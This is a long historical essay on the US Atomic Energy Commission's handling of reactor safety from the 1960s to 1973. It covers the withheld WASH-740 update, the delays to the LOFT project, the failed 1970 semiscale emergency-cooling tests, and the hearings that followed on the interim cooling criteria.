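The AEC turned down several requests for the papers over the next few years. In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who had already criticised the agency for testing nuclear weapons in his state, asked to see the update. The commissioners refused, but a senator was harder to ignore, so they promised a new study instead. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff had so many licence applications to review that they made no progress on it in 1971. In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead what became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975,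 which the AEC's general manager hoped would bury WASH-740.

Ramey, who had said "Yes, sir" to Holifield nine years earlier, did not want to repeat the experience. He resisted letting Rasmussen estimate the consequences of an accident as well as its probability, joking in January 1973, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He continued to resist until May.

The AEC released the old papers after Myron Cherry, a lawyer who represented anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue for the update and the agency's leaders decided in 1973 that they had no choice. Their concern about the estimate of 45,000 deaths was one reason they came to see Rasmussen's work as a solution. At a Joint Committee hearing that September, Rasmussen called the upper-limit calculations in WASH-740 "far from reality".

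The public got a file of working papers because there was no finished report to release. In 1980, the journalist Karl Grossman wrote to the NRC for a single page from the file, which he identified as "Document 136", an April 1965 letter to Szawlewicz (Grossman 1980).

### Was it suppression?

Daniel Ford, who worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists to obtain AEC records under the Freedom of Information Act, accused senior officials of a general cover-up in which they suppressed alarming reports by their own scientists and pressed those scientists to keep quiet. The WASH-740 update fits the charge of suppression well, but it is a weaker example of scientists being pressed to keep quiet. AEC staff pushed Brookhaven to change its assumptions, but Downes refused, and Brookhaven itself chose to drop the death toll.

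Walker also uses the word "suppress", but he does not think that the AEC kept any important discovery from other scientists. Brookhaven had better computer models than in 1957 for how radioactivity might spread, but they did not change the basic conclusion that a large reactor will do more harm than a small one if all the safety systems fail. Nobody could say how likely such a failure was. Walker sympathises with the officials who expected opponents to use the figures to frighten people. He still considers the decision not to publish "inept as well as ill-advised", because people throughout the nuclear industry, and some of its critics, already knew about the study. By showing the drafts to the industry while misleading everybody else, the AEC gave its opponents much more to use against it than the figures alone would have.

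Walker is probably right about the science, but Congress and the public had uses for the figures that engineers did not. In 1965 the Joint Committee was deciding whether to keep the limit on compensation at $560 million, and Brookhaven's unpublished estimate of the damage was about thirty times that. The number probably would not have changed the vote, since Congress had set the same limit in 1957 despite knowing about the $7 billion estimate. But the members who voted in 1965 should have had the chance to consider it.

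The AEC's dual mandate explains much of its decision not to publish. Its worries about public opinion and Price-Anderson were both worries about the industry's growth. An agency with no duty to promote nuclear power would have had less reason to care about either, though it might still have hesitated to publish a worst case without being able to say how likely it was. The regulatory staff ran the study and had their own building by then, but this gave them little independence. Officials from Reactor Development sat on the steering committee, and the commissioners still made the final decision.

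A separate regulator would still have had to deal with the Joint Committee, which wanted reactors built as much as the AEC did. Holifield had asked for the update, and he approved the letter that replaced it.

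## Who decided what reactor safety research was done?

By autumn 1966 the AEC's experts could no longer be sure that a containment building would hold if the core of a large reactor melted. Protecting the public now depended mainly on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested at close to full size. The regulatory staff needed experiments, but the Reactor Development division controlled the money and the laboratory contracts.

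### Who could order an experiment

Milton Shaw had run the AEC's Reactor Development division since late 1964. He was a former aide to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the navy's nuclear submarines, and he shared Rickover's faith in strict quality control and his abrasive manner. By 1967 Shaw's division had 25 contractors working on more than 50 safety projects. Oak Ridge studied the behaviour of fission products, Hanford studied containment, and Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois studied how hot fuel cladding reacts with steam. The largest effort was at the National Reactor Testing Station in the Idaho desert, where the oil company Phillips Petroleum ran the safety tests.

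The regulatory staff and the ACRS could only ask for research. The AEC set up a steering committee on safety research in 1965, but arguments over money and priorities continued. Peter Morris, the head of reactor licensing, complained that his staff urgently needed to know projects' costs and completion dates so that they could say which mattered most. The regulators and the ACRS also wanted a study of whether a plant could be designed to withstand a core meltdown if its emergency cooling failed. According to Walker, Shaw and his staff ignored the requests.

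Shaw had some expert support for this. In October 1966 the AEC had appointed a task force on core melting under William Ergen of Oak Ridge, with six members from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes. A year later it reported that nobody could be certain containment would survive a meltdown, but it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that might cope with one. It had more confidence in emergency cooling, though it too wanted more experiments. Some members, including Ergen, thought many of its conclusions were judgements rather than solid fact.

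### The Loss-of-Fluid Test

In 1963, Phillips started a $19.4 million project to study loss-of-coolant accidents, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). *The Shaw Effect* (2024), a chapter of Idaho National Laboratory's history of itself, describes the original plan. Phillips would build a reactor producing 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of the output of a large commercial plant, and then deliberately destroy it. Operators would break an 18-inch pipe, let the water escape and add no more. Instruments would track the melting fuel and measure how much radioactivity might reach the atmosphere. Phillips expected to run the test in the winter of 1968.

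Commercial manufacturers were switching from stainless-steel cladding to a zirconium alloy, so in 1965 Phillips redesigned LOFT's fuel and repeated its safety studies. In 1967 the AEC changed the project's purpose. LOFT would now test whether emergency cooling could stop a core from melting and check the computer models that the industry and the AEC used to predict this. The regulatory staff and Shaw's division agreed that the change was essential.

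The new plan began with "semiscale" tests on a small model of a reactor's cooling system with an electrically heated core. The full LOFT reactor would come later.

| Stage | Purpose | Phillips's schedule in 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiscale, no emergency cooling | Measure the forces as water rushes out of a broken pipe | Finish by February 1969 |
| Semiscale, with emergency cooling | Inject water at different rates and places | Finish by July 1969 |
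| LOFT without nuclear fuel | Compare a larger system with the small tests and the models | Before the nuclear tests |
| LOFT with nuclear fuel | Break a pipe in a working reactor and turn on the emergency cooling | May to December 1971 |
| LOFT with weakened cooling | Find out what happens if the water arrives too slowly | January to September 1972 |

By early 1970 Shaw's division did not expect the nuclear tests to begin until late 1974. The first took place in December 1978.

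### What each group wanted

Reactor manufacturers thought they already knew enough. In 1967 Theodore Rockwell, speaking for an industry task force, told Shaw that the AEC's research was too slow to help designers and spent too much effort on accidents that would almost certainly never happen. He said at a meeting the next year that "many of our problems exist because of the unreal world we have built". A representative of the manufacturer Combustion Engineering predicted that utilities would put reactors in populated areas before any results came in.

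The companies spent considerable sums on their own safety systems and shared the cost of some AEC projects, but they refused to take over more of the programme. They thought the AEC should pay for the research because it and the ACRS had raised the safety questions. At a meeting in November 1969, one executive complained that LOFT was "soaking up money and manpower and just not getting anywhere".

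The ACRS wanted more research, sooner, before the owners of plants under construction applied for operating licences. In March 1967 its executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote of the safety systems in new plants, "It is difficult to say just how much margin, if any, exists". Some committee members thought LOFT would produce uniquely valuable information, while others doubted that such a small reactor could reveal much about large ones. They agreed that it should not displace work they considered more urgent, such as research on core melting.

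The regulatory staff took a position between the two. They thought existing designs were basically sound but could not rule out the accidents that Rockwell dismissed. Edson Case, who was in charge of reactor standards, said that the AEC could extrapolate from small plants to large ones, but asked "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations". Case also told the Joint Committee that the analysis done for LOFT was already useful in licensing. The staff continued to approve plants while waiting for the rest. Clifford Beck, who had led the WASH-740 update, pointed out that the AEC had never been able to answer every safety question before it issued a licence.

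### Why LOFT fell behind

According to Walker, the 1967 redesign virtually stopped construction for two years. Idaho National Laboratory dates the complete halt from May 1968 to October 1970. It also reports that suppliers delivered major pumps and heat exchangers late and that the specifications for pipes and steam generators changed.

Shaw blamed Phillips. In July 1968 he complained of "management and engineering inadequacies" and saw little chance that the company would correct them. Phillips promised to review its work but denied that anything was seriously wrong. The AEC may have made the problem worse. In 1965 it looked for a new contractor to run most of the Idaho site and wanted one that intended to invest in the nuclear industry. Phillips had no such plans, so it lost most of the site to a new company, Idaho Nuclear. It kept only the safety research, which gave it little reason to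 assign its best engineers to that work. In 1969 Idaho Nuclear took over LOFT as well, with Phillips as a minority shareholder.

Shaw's own quality rules also caused delay. He had seen poor workmanship at another Idaho reactor, where technicians had installed all sixteen drive units for the control cylinders backwards and an earlier mistake with a cooling pipe had delayed it by a year and cost millions of dollars. He argued that a bad pump or valve could ruin LOFT's results. He also wanted the project to help produce standards for commercial plants. These plants needed to meet as many as 5,000 engineering standards, but professional bodies had written only about 100 of them specifically for reactors.

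Phillips replied that LOFT was not a commercial plant and that its builders intended it to have an accident. The company expected the rules to bring extensive redesign and long delays without much benefit. The requirements were so strict that some suppliers would not bid to make one of the pumps. Shaw was right that faulty parts could spoil an experiment, but he wanted to use one reactor both to answer an urgent safety question and to set an example of good manufacturing, and the manufacturing standards delayed the safety research.

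### The breeder comes first

Money became tighter just as the AEC needed more of it. In 1967, as the Vietnam War and new social programmes pushed up federal spending, President Johnson ordered agencies to cut spending of already allocated funds by 10 per cent. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed agencies' spending plans for the president, asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing large numbers of reactors it had judged safe. The AEC replied that it had issued permits to build, not licences to operate, and that "many safety issues remain to be resolved or to be better understood". The bureau did not insist on cutting the safety research budget, but it refused the large increases the AEC wanted.

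Shaw then had to divide the money between light-water reactors, which utilities were ordering by the dozen, and the breeder, which was still years from commercial use. The AEC spent more than $30 million a year on light-water safety research in the mid-1960s, but about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970.

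*Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, written in Physics Today by a former employee of the Los Alamos laboratory, calls Shaw "the key player" in narrowing the civilian programme to the breeder. Shaw's superiors also wanted to concentrate on the breeder. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the uranium-235 that light-water reactors rely on, and a breeder can turn much of the rest into fuel. The AEC told President Kennedy in 1962 that the breeder was crucial to the country's future energy supply. Holifield called it "indispensable" and complained that the AEC was moving too slowly, and in 1970 Seaborg described it as "a priority national goal". Walker concludes that Shaw would have moved money back to light-water safety only if the commissioners had told him to, but they supported his choice.

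Shaw also doubted that the largest accidents deserved so much study. According to the writer Robert Pool, quoted in Nuclear Green's *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety* (2010), Shaw considered a main pipe suddenly breaking in two an academic fantasy and expected real accidents to start with small breakdowns. The blog, by the son of an Oak Ridge chemist, treats this view as disastrous, but Shaw was partly right. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that smaller pipe breaks and long power failures were greater risks than the rupture of a large pipe, which Herbert Kouts, the former ACRS chairman, lists among the study's main lessons (Kouts (1981), in *Nuclear Power*). However, a reactor may need emergency cooling after a small break too, and the AEC had little experimental evidence that the cooling would work.

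### The laboratory scientists

The budget squeeze forced Idaho Nuclear to lay off researchers and angered those who stayed. According to Idaho National Laboratory, scientists wrote to their state's members of Congress to blame Washington for mismanaging LOFT, and some suspected Shaw of taking LOFT's money for the breeder. In a September 1970 letter cited by the laboratory, one employee told Senator Len Jordan that a "deteriorating situation" was getting worse. Many came to believe that the managers were vindictive and were getting rid of people who disagreed with them.

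Robert Gillette, a reporter for the journal *Science*, investigated these complaints in 1972. Idaho National Laboratory lists three articles from that September, the last titled "Critics Charge Conflicts of Interest". Scientists in Idaho Falls would meet him only in secret. They picked him up at night on a back street and drove him to one of their homes, which Gillette thought showed "how far relations between the AEC and Idaho have deteriorated". Charles Leeper, a manager at the company then running the laboratory, defended Shaw and said that "the highly creative days and the permissive times are behind us".

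*Seventies*, an unsigned and undated online history of reactor safety, summarises the charges in the *Science* series. The charges included taking money from light-water safety research to speed up the breeder, showing little interest in the regulators' need for technical help, and forbidding safety researchers to contact the regulatory staff directly. If Shaw's division did forbid direct contact, the regulators were losing the daily access to scientists that the AEC had once cited as a reason not to split the agency.

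Some of the anger had little to do with safety. People were losing their jobs, and scientists who had chosen their own research problems now had to follow detailed procedures from Washington. The suspicion about LOFT's money needs qualifying. Walker found that its allocations rose gradually, although the laboratory's history says that officials sometimes held back funds that Congress had appropriated. The budget did more obvious damage to other light-water research, where the AEC suspended or ended a number of tests. But the scientists' technical doubts were serious. Kouts recalls that "many earnest and informed scientists" from the AEC's laboratories expressed reservations about its emergency cooling rules at public hearings in 1972 and 1973.

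### Conflict of interest or lack of money?

A regulator with its own laboratory could still have hired a weak contractor, and it would probably still have redesigned LOFT in 1967. Walker doubts that tight budgets were the main cause of LOFT's delay. Shaw's quality rules came from his experience as an engineer, and if anything they made him look too careful.

A shortage of money is a weaker explanation for the cuts to the rest of the research. The $7 million that breeder safety received in fiscal 1970 was about as much as light-water safety research had lost since the mid-1960s. Restoring the lost money would have taken about 3 per cent of the AEC's fiscal 1969 spending on civilian reactor development, by the Senate committee's figures. The Bureau of the Budget limited what the AEC could spend, but the AEC chose to put the breeder first. More money also became available once safety research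 was a public issue. Kouts writes that by 1981 the programme's budget was nearly ten times what it had been in the early 1970s, though inflation accounts for part of the increase.

The conflict of interest did the most harm by influencing which research was done. This could happen even if Shaw cared about safety. He could sincerely believe that good engineering would prevent a meltdown and that the country needed breeders, and he did not need to persuade the regulators because the commissioners and the Joint Committee supported him. In June 1970 an ACRS member told the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* that the committee would increasingly face "problems with less factual information on hand than we would like".

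Researchers in Idaho were still running the semiscale tests of emergency cooling that November, sixteen months after Phillips had planned to finish them, and the results came as a shock.

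## What did the failed cooling tests of 1970 show, and what did the AEC do?

In late 1970, researchers in Idaho injected emergency cooling water into a small model of a reactor with a broken pipe, and most of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the computer models the AEC relied on to judge whether plants were safe could miss something important, though they did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. The agency tried to keep the results quiet for several months, then issued new rules less than four weeks after a newspaper reported the results.

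### Water that never reached the core

Experiments in Idaho and elsewhere that summer had already given the researchers some reason to worry. The results suggested that after a loss of coolant, a core might get hotter and emergency water might refill the reactor more slowly than engineers had assumed. In November and December, Idaho Nuclear ran four semiscale tests to see how well the emergency water would work.

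The model imitated a pressurised-water reactor, with its water held at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. When a pipe breaks in such a system, the pressure drops and the water flashes into steam and rushes out, a stage engineers call blowdown. The emergency water sits in a separate tank under compressed nitrogen. Once the pressure in the reactor falls below that in the tank, a valve opens and the nitrogen pushes the water in.

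*Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes how steam escaped after the engineers broke the pipe that normally carries water into the vessel. The steam had to leave through that pipe, so it flowed backwards, down through the core and up to the break, and met the emergency water on the way. In one test the valve opened nine seconds after the break, and for the next eight to ten seconds the steam swept most of the incoming water out with it.

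As the steam slowed, water collected below the core until it blocked the steam's route to the break. Pressure built up behind the water until the steam pushed it aside and escaped, and then the pressure built up again. This happened about twice a second. While cold water was still coming in, it condensed some of the steam and limited the pressure. After the tank ran dry, nearly all the collected water went out of the break, apparently pushed by the steam. The tank had held about 160 pounds of water, enough to cover the core, but the vessel never contained more than about 75 pounds, which was not enough to reach the bottom of the core.

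The engineers suspected several faults in their own apparatus and tried to remove them one at a time. The series eventually included six tests.

| Test | What the engineers changed | What happened to the emergency water |
|---|---|---|
| 845 | Injected emergency water for the first time, into the gap around the core | Steam carried it straight out of the break |
| 846 | Injected it more slowly into the chamber below the core, and made the break smaller | Some collected, then left soon after injection ended |
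| 847 | Altered the resistance to flow in the pipes | The same |
| 848 | Shut off the nitrogen, in case the gas was blowing the water out | The same |
| 849 | Added a bypass around a low point in the pipes, where trapped water might have held back the steam | The same |
| 850 | Injected no emergency water, for comparison | None to lose |

According to Walker, about 90 per cent of the emergency water was lost in the four tests of 1970. In February 1971 Idaho Nuclear told the AEC that its preliminary analysis showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

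### How much could a nine-inch core prove?

The model used 120 electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It had only one loop of pipe to carry water out of the vessel and back. Commercial plants had two to four, so emergency water could still reach the core through the unbroken loops. With a single loop, the water was much more likely to bypass the core and leave through the break.

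A small vessel also has more hot metal for each pound of water than a large one. Olson lists water boiling off hot metal as a possible source of the steam that drove the emergency water out, so the effect may have been stronger in the model than it would be in a plant.

The tests also revealed less about fuel temperature than the phrase "little or no cooling" suggests. Olson found no significant overall difference in cladding temperature between the tests with emergency water and the one without. But to keep the heaters from overheating, the operators had switched them off before the emergency water started to flow, so the water had less heat to remove than it would in a reactor.

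*Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report* (Olson and Heiselmann, 1972), the test engineers' account of Test 845, warned that the differences between the model and a large reactor made "any direct extrapolation" invalid. Some later summaries omit this warning. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, a short history for the public, states that steam pressure "would prevent any emergency water from getting to the core" in certain cases, but does not mention how little the apparatus resembled a power plant.

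However, the AEC had built the model to test whether its computer programs could predict what happens when a pipe breaks, not to imitate a plant, and the programs had not predicted this result. Walker quotes one of the scientists, who was fairly sure that emergency water would flood a real core but added that "our difficulty is that we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

### Cladding that swelled and shattered

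Early in 1971, scientists at Oak Ridge reported that even if the water reached the core, it might not be able to flow between the fuel rods.

A fuel rod's metal cladding contains gas under pressure. In normal operation the water outside pushes back, but after a pipe breaks, the water pressure drops and the cladding gets hotter and softer. It can then swell like a balloon and narrow the channels between the rods. Industry experiments had indicated that it would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but Oak Ridge found that it might swell by more than 100 per cent.

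The cladding could also become brittle. Hache and Chung (2001), in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria*, explain that hot zirconium alloy takes up oxygen from steam. This forms a brittle layer of oxide on the surface and a brittle layer of oxygen-rich metal beneath it. Only the metal further in can still bear a load, and it gets thinner the longer the cladding stays hot. The tube wall is little more than half a millimetre thick.

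The emergency water itself can then break the rod. At first a film of steam keeps the water away from the hot cladding. When the cladding has cooled to about 900 to 1,100°F, the film collapses, the water touches the metal, and the sudden chill may shatter it. If enough rods break, the fragments can block the flow of water and the fuel may still melt. William Ergen's task force had warned in 1967 that cooling would work only if the core stayed "in place and essentially intact".

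Manufacturers maintained that the cladding would not fail as long as it stayed below 2,700°F. Oak Ridge found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F, so a limit on temperature alone was not enough. Embrittlement did not look like a major problem if the water arrived promptly, but the Idaho tests had just cast doubt on whether it would.

### The regulators take stock

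The Idaho results caught the regulatory staff unprepared. In March 1971 Harold Price, the director of regulation, told the ACRS that his staff was unsure of its position. Five plants were ready for a decision, and dozens more were behind them. The staff was no longer certain that it could testify "with reasonable assurance" that the emergency cooling in several of them was adequate.

Price had recently set up a task force of senior regulators to look at unresolved safety questions. He now told it to examine the methods for predicting how emergency cooling would perform and to write a paper within a month. Its chairman was Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering who had chaired the ACRS and had been Price's technical adviser since 1970.

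Hanauer had heard that Idaho Nuclear was about to dismiss some of the people best able to work on the problem, and he went to see Andrew Pressesky, who was in charge of nuclear safety in Milton Shaw's Reactor Development division. Pressesky confirmed that eight of the twelve researchers on the LOFT support work would lose their jobs before the end of the fiscal year unless more money was found. He also said that the laboratory had taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one and that there was "no money to put [it] back together".

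"Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" Hanauer asked. Pressesky answered by describing the Oak Ridge results.

Hanauer was investigating the regulators' most urgent safety question, but he could not order a repeat of the experiment or keep the people who had run it. Shaw's division had done nothing improper, since replacing a crude model with a better one is ordinary laboratory practice, but it had made the decision without considering the regulators' needs.

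### Keeping it quiet

Price wanted no public discussion of the Idaho tests until the task force had reported. This was understandable at first, because the results were preliminary and easy to misread. But the AEC also withheld the results from the Joint Committee, despite its legal duty to keep the committee informed.

The secret was hard to keep. In mid-February a researcher had told colleagues at a reactor safety meeting that the LOFT support programme faced new budget cuts, and had asked industry for money. Rumours about the tests then spread among scientists. After two members of the Joint Committee heard about the problem while visiting the Idaho site, Glenn Seaborg hurriedly wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore. Seaborg acknowledged that the safety margins "may not be as large" as previously predicted and that the AEC expected to delay some licences.

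The committee published the letter, and intervenors and manufacturers demanded details. One industry official asked how companies could explain the situation to their customers when the AEC "has said nothing". On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* put the semiscale tests on its front page and suggested that licensing delays could "trigger a nationwide power shortage".

The AEC stressed in a press release the next day that a loss-of-coolant accident was very unlikely, that plants had many other safety systems, and that the model was not an accurate copy of a reactor. This was all true, but it would have been more convincing three months earlier. Some opponents called on the AEC to stop issuing licences and to shut down the eleven plants already running. President Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, told Seaborg that the case raised doubts about the "adequacy and effectiveness" of the AEC's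 safety research.

Seaborg telephoned the White House budget office to ask for research money "on a crash basis". The office reluctantly offered $2 million, though one AEC manager thought the programme needed another $30 million or $40 million.

### The interim criteria

Hanauer's task force could not finish in a month. With help from Idaho Nuclear, it reviewed the computer programs that manufacturers used to design emergency cooling systems and the AEC used to check them. Most members concluded that the designs were generally cautious. Others thought the programs were unproven and unreliable on important points, and wanted more experiments before anyone relied on the programs.

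The commissioners decided not to wait for the members to agree. On 19 June 1971 they announced interim criteria, based on the task force's preliminary findings, that every light-water plant would have to meet. The criteria took effect when the AEC published them ten days later. After a loss of coolant:

- the cladding must not get hotter than 2,300°F;
- no more than 1 per cent of the cladding may react with water or steam;
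- the core must keep a shape that water can still cool;
- the cladding must cool down "before [it] is so embrittled as to fail during or after quenching".

The AEC also told manufacturers to assume that any emergency water injected during blowdown would be lost. This took account of the semiscale result, in which the model's tank emptied before blowdown ended and nearly all the water went out of the break. But the AEC estimated that in a power plant only a quarter to a third of the water would enter during blowdown, and the rest would arrive afterward.

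Owners of newer plants had three months to submit an analysis of their emergency cooling. Plants licensed before 1968, which had only rudimentary systems, had until July 1974 to improve them. Some owners would have to cut their reactors' power, by an estimated 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point units in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point II near New York. The trade journal *Nucleonics Week* reported that the prospect "sent a shock wave through the industry". Shaw complained that the rules were too cautious, but the manufacturers did not find them unreasonable. The ACRS approved them as "an interim solution only" and asked for more research on the computer programs and the cooling systems.

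The AEC considered emergency cooling acceptable if "the calculated course" of the accident stayed within the limits, according to AEC wording quoted in Robinson's federal appeals court opinion, *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, Petitioners, v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). No plant had to show this by experiment. The new rules therefore depended on the same kind of computer model that the semiscale tests had called into question. The AEC tried to compensate by telling manufacturers which assumptions to use. It soon added to these instructions, and by December the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was reviewing amendments that covered the models of two more manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock and Wilcox, according to its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972).

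### Why the AEC would not wait

The AEC had more than fifty plant applications under review in early 1971, and several parts of the country were short of generating capacity. Pastore had complained to Seaborg about "undue delays" in licensing, and the Joint Committee planned to open hearings on the subject on 22 June. The AEC wanted an answer on emergency cooling before then.

The 29 members of the AEC's licensing boards were also due to meet in late June. Opponents of individual plants had begun to bring up emergency cooling at hearings, and the boards would have to rule on it. Seaborg spoke of "an immediate problem to solve with respect to the attitudes of licensing boards".

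The White House was interested too. Nixon was preparing a message to Congress on energy, and in April Seaborg had talked to him and his cabinet about the advantages of the breeder. Nixon joked that he had never worried about nuclear hazards until he saw an advertisement showing how close the San Onofre plant was to his house in California. Seaborg assured him that the probability of an accident was "so small it's difficult to estimate". The AEC had tried to estimate it in 1965 and found it difficult.

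On 4 June Nixon called the breeder "our best hope today" for meeting the demand for clean and economical energy. He also hoped supporting it would win over Chet Holifield, whose House committee would handle his plans to reorganise the government. After CBS News contrasted Nixon's enthusiasm with the criticism of the semiscale tests, White House officials began to worry that the dispute would damage the energy programme.

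Walker concludes that the AEC published the criteria so quickly mainly for political reasons, since on technical grounds it could have waited for more data. The case for waiting is weaker than Walker suggests, because eleven plants were already running and provisional limits were better for them than none. The AEC is harder to defend for announcing the limits before the task force had settled its disagreements, and then presenting them as a reason for confidence. Price told reporters on 19 June that he was "confident" the systems would keep core temperatures under control.

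A separate regulator would have faced the same pressure to issue licences, but it would not have had its own breeder programme to protect. Its chairman also would not have been promoting reactors to the president while his staff tried to work out whether the reactors' emergency cooling was adequate.

### The AEC's case and its critics

Seaborg and Shaw did not think there was a serious technical problem. Shaw complained that people had made "a big thing" out of "a little bit of data". The regulatory staff took the results more seriously but did not think existing designs were fundamentally flawed. Emergency systems had improved a great deal in five years, with more water, faster delivery and more backup equipment. Other experiments, including tests of the sprays that cool a core from above, had matched the predictions. By the autumn, however, some of the staff's experts were questioning the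 tests of how well heat passed from the fuel to the water.

The staff also pointed to the pessimistic assumptions in its calculations, which were that the pipe would break completely in two, that no emergency water would reach the core during blowdown, and that every fuel rod would get as hot as the hottest. Such assumptions provide a margin against errors in what a model includes, but they offer less protection against effects it leaves out, such as the one the semiscale tests had just revealed. A staff member told *Science* that until the research was complete, the regulators would have to make decisions with "a certain lesser degree of cheerfulness".

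The AEC did not claim that its rules made plants risk-free. When Ralph Nader and the environmental group Friends of the Earth later asked it to shut down twenty reactors or reduce their power, it replied that the law required only "reasonable assurance" of safety. As Robinson recounts, the court upheld the AEC's refusal in 1975 but declined to review the interim criteria.

The Union of Concerned Scientists made the most prominent attack on the AEC's position. The group had started in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam War and the arms race, and had recently intervened against an operating licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. In a July 1971 report, it said emergency cooling systems were "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident and warned of a peacetime catastrophe that might be worse than anything the country had known. It wanted the AEC to stop issuing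 operating licences until the AEC had resolved the question, and it wanted an independent group to assess the plants already running.

The report contained no new evidence, and "likely to fail" went further than the semiscale tests could support, since they had shown only that the AEC could not be sure the cooling would work. But the report put a difficult subject into terms journalists could use, and the television networks covered it.

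In its second report, three months later, the group examined the interim criteria and was more specific. It argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high, that the computer programs were "highly inadequate", and that the rules were "operationally vague and meaningless" because they assumed that the core would keep its shape. Some of the AEC's own experts privately had similar doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, told the agency that his staff feared cladding could become brittle below 2,300°F in some conditions. They also wondered how the criteria would ensure that the core kept its shape.

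Oak Ridge's figures supported the first of these doubts, since 35 minutes at 1,950°F was enough to make cladding brittle. The criteria required operators to cool the cladding before it became too brittle, but they set no time limit and did not define "too brittle." Cottrell accepted that "the wide gaps in our knowledge" made it impossible to write definitive rules yet, and offered to help improve the interim ones.

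On 30 November 1971 the AEC opened a formal rulemaking to decide whether to keep the interim criteria or change them. The criteria were supposed to reassure the licensing boards but did not. In December the board for Indian Point II announced that it did not have enough information to license the plant, given the uncertainties about emergency cooling and the criteria.

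## What did the 1972–73 hearings on emergency cooling establish?

The AEC planned a short hearing on its interim cooling criteria, but the hearing ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973. It established that experts inside the AEC and its laboratories disagreed about the criteria more than the agency had let the public know. The AEC tightened its limits as a result of the hearing, but the hearing could not establish whether emergency cooling would work in a full-size plant, because nobody had yet tried it in a working reactor.

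### Why it took eighteen months

Federal agencies usually make rules by publishing a draft and inviting written comments. For the cooling criteria, the AEC added some courtroom procedures and described this as an experiment. Participants could question each other's witnesses and ask for the documents those witnesses relied on, but could not subpoena anyone. The commissioners promised to base their decision only on the hearing record.

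The hearings had seven main participants: the regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of sixty citizen groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists advised the alliance on technical matters, mainly through Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A hearing board took the evidence. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that its members were AEC employees.

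Participants had the right to question witnesses, and doing so took up much of the hearing. By April 1973 the hearing had run for 122 days, and the intervenors had spent more than 50 of them questioning other participants' experts, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The transcript had passed 22,000 pages. The staff also prolonged the hearing when it changed its mind and, in October 1972, filed new testimony proposing stricter limits, which the other participants then had to respond to.

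The intervenors had few other places to raise the subject. In late 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists was contesting the operating licence for the Pilgrim plant, and ten of its 31 safety objections concerned the AEC's cooling rules. The licensing board refused to consider the group's challenges to the interim criteria because it could raise them in the rulemaking, as the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) recounts.

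The AEC did not let the hearing consider what might cause a pipe to break or how likely a break was. The staff argued that a rule for emergency cooling has to assume that the accident has already happened. The intervenors called the board's rulings on what they could discuss "prejudicial misconduct". The staff had the better argument about the limits themselves, since a core needs the same amount of cooling whatever broke the pipe. But the AEC had often reassured the public that such an accident was very unlikely, and the intervenors could not question its witnesses about that. The AEC dealt with the likelihood in a separate environmental statement.

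### The advisers who would not testify

The ACRS had approved the interim criteria only as a temporary solution, so the intervenors wanted to question its members. The committee refused to let its members or staff appear. Its chairman explained why in a short letter to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, titled *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*. Siess (1972) wrote that the committee should advise the public only through written reports "which represent a consensus of the Committee".

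The commissioners accepted this and let participants send written questions instead. In one answer, the committee acknowledged that some parts of the cooling analysis had not yet been "proven to be conservative". It still thought the AEC could allow for the uncertainty and that plants of current design could run without undue risk to the public.

Speaking only by consensus protects a committee's members from pressure and gives the agency clear advice, but it also hides how far they disagree, which is what the intervenors wanted to find out. In 1956 Harvey Brooks had revealed how widely ACRS members differed over the Detroit breeder, but nobody could get that kind of information from the committee in 1972.

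### What the AEC's own experts thought

The regulatory staff and the laboratories were more open. In February 1972 the commissioners ordered the release of internal memos that the law allowed them to withhold. The staff eventually handed over more than 50,000 pages, including early drafts of its testimony, its consultants' criticisms, and over a hundred pages of secretaries' notes from meetings.

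Besides thirteen witnesses who supported its position, the AEC's regulatory staff called five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the company then running the safety tests in Idaho. Some of these twelve disagreed with parts of the staff's case, at least at first. The staff also put on record the views of two of its own members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who largely rejected its original position. In June 1971, before the AEC announced the interim criteria, the two men had told Stephen Hanauer's task force that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing.

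Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had a similar worry. He wrote to Schlesinger in February 1972 that he distrusted elaborate calculations nobody had checked with large experiments. William Cottrell, who ran the laboratory's nuclear safety work, had already passed on his staff's doubts about the 2,300°F limit.

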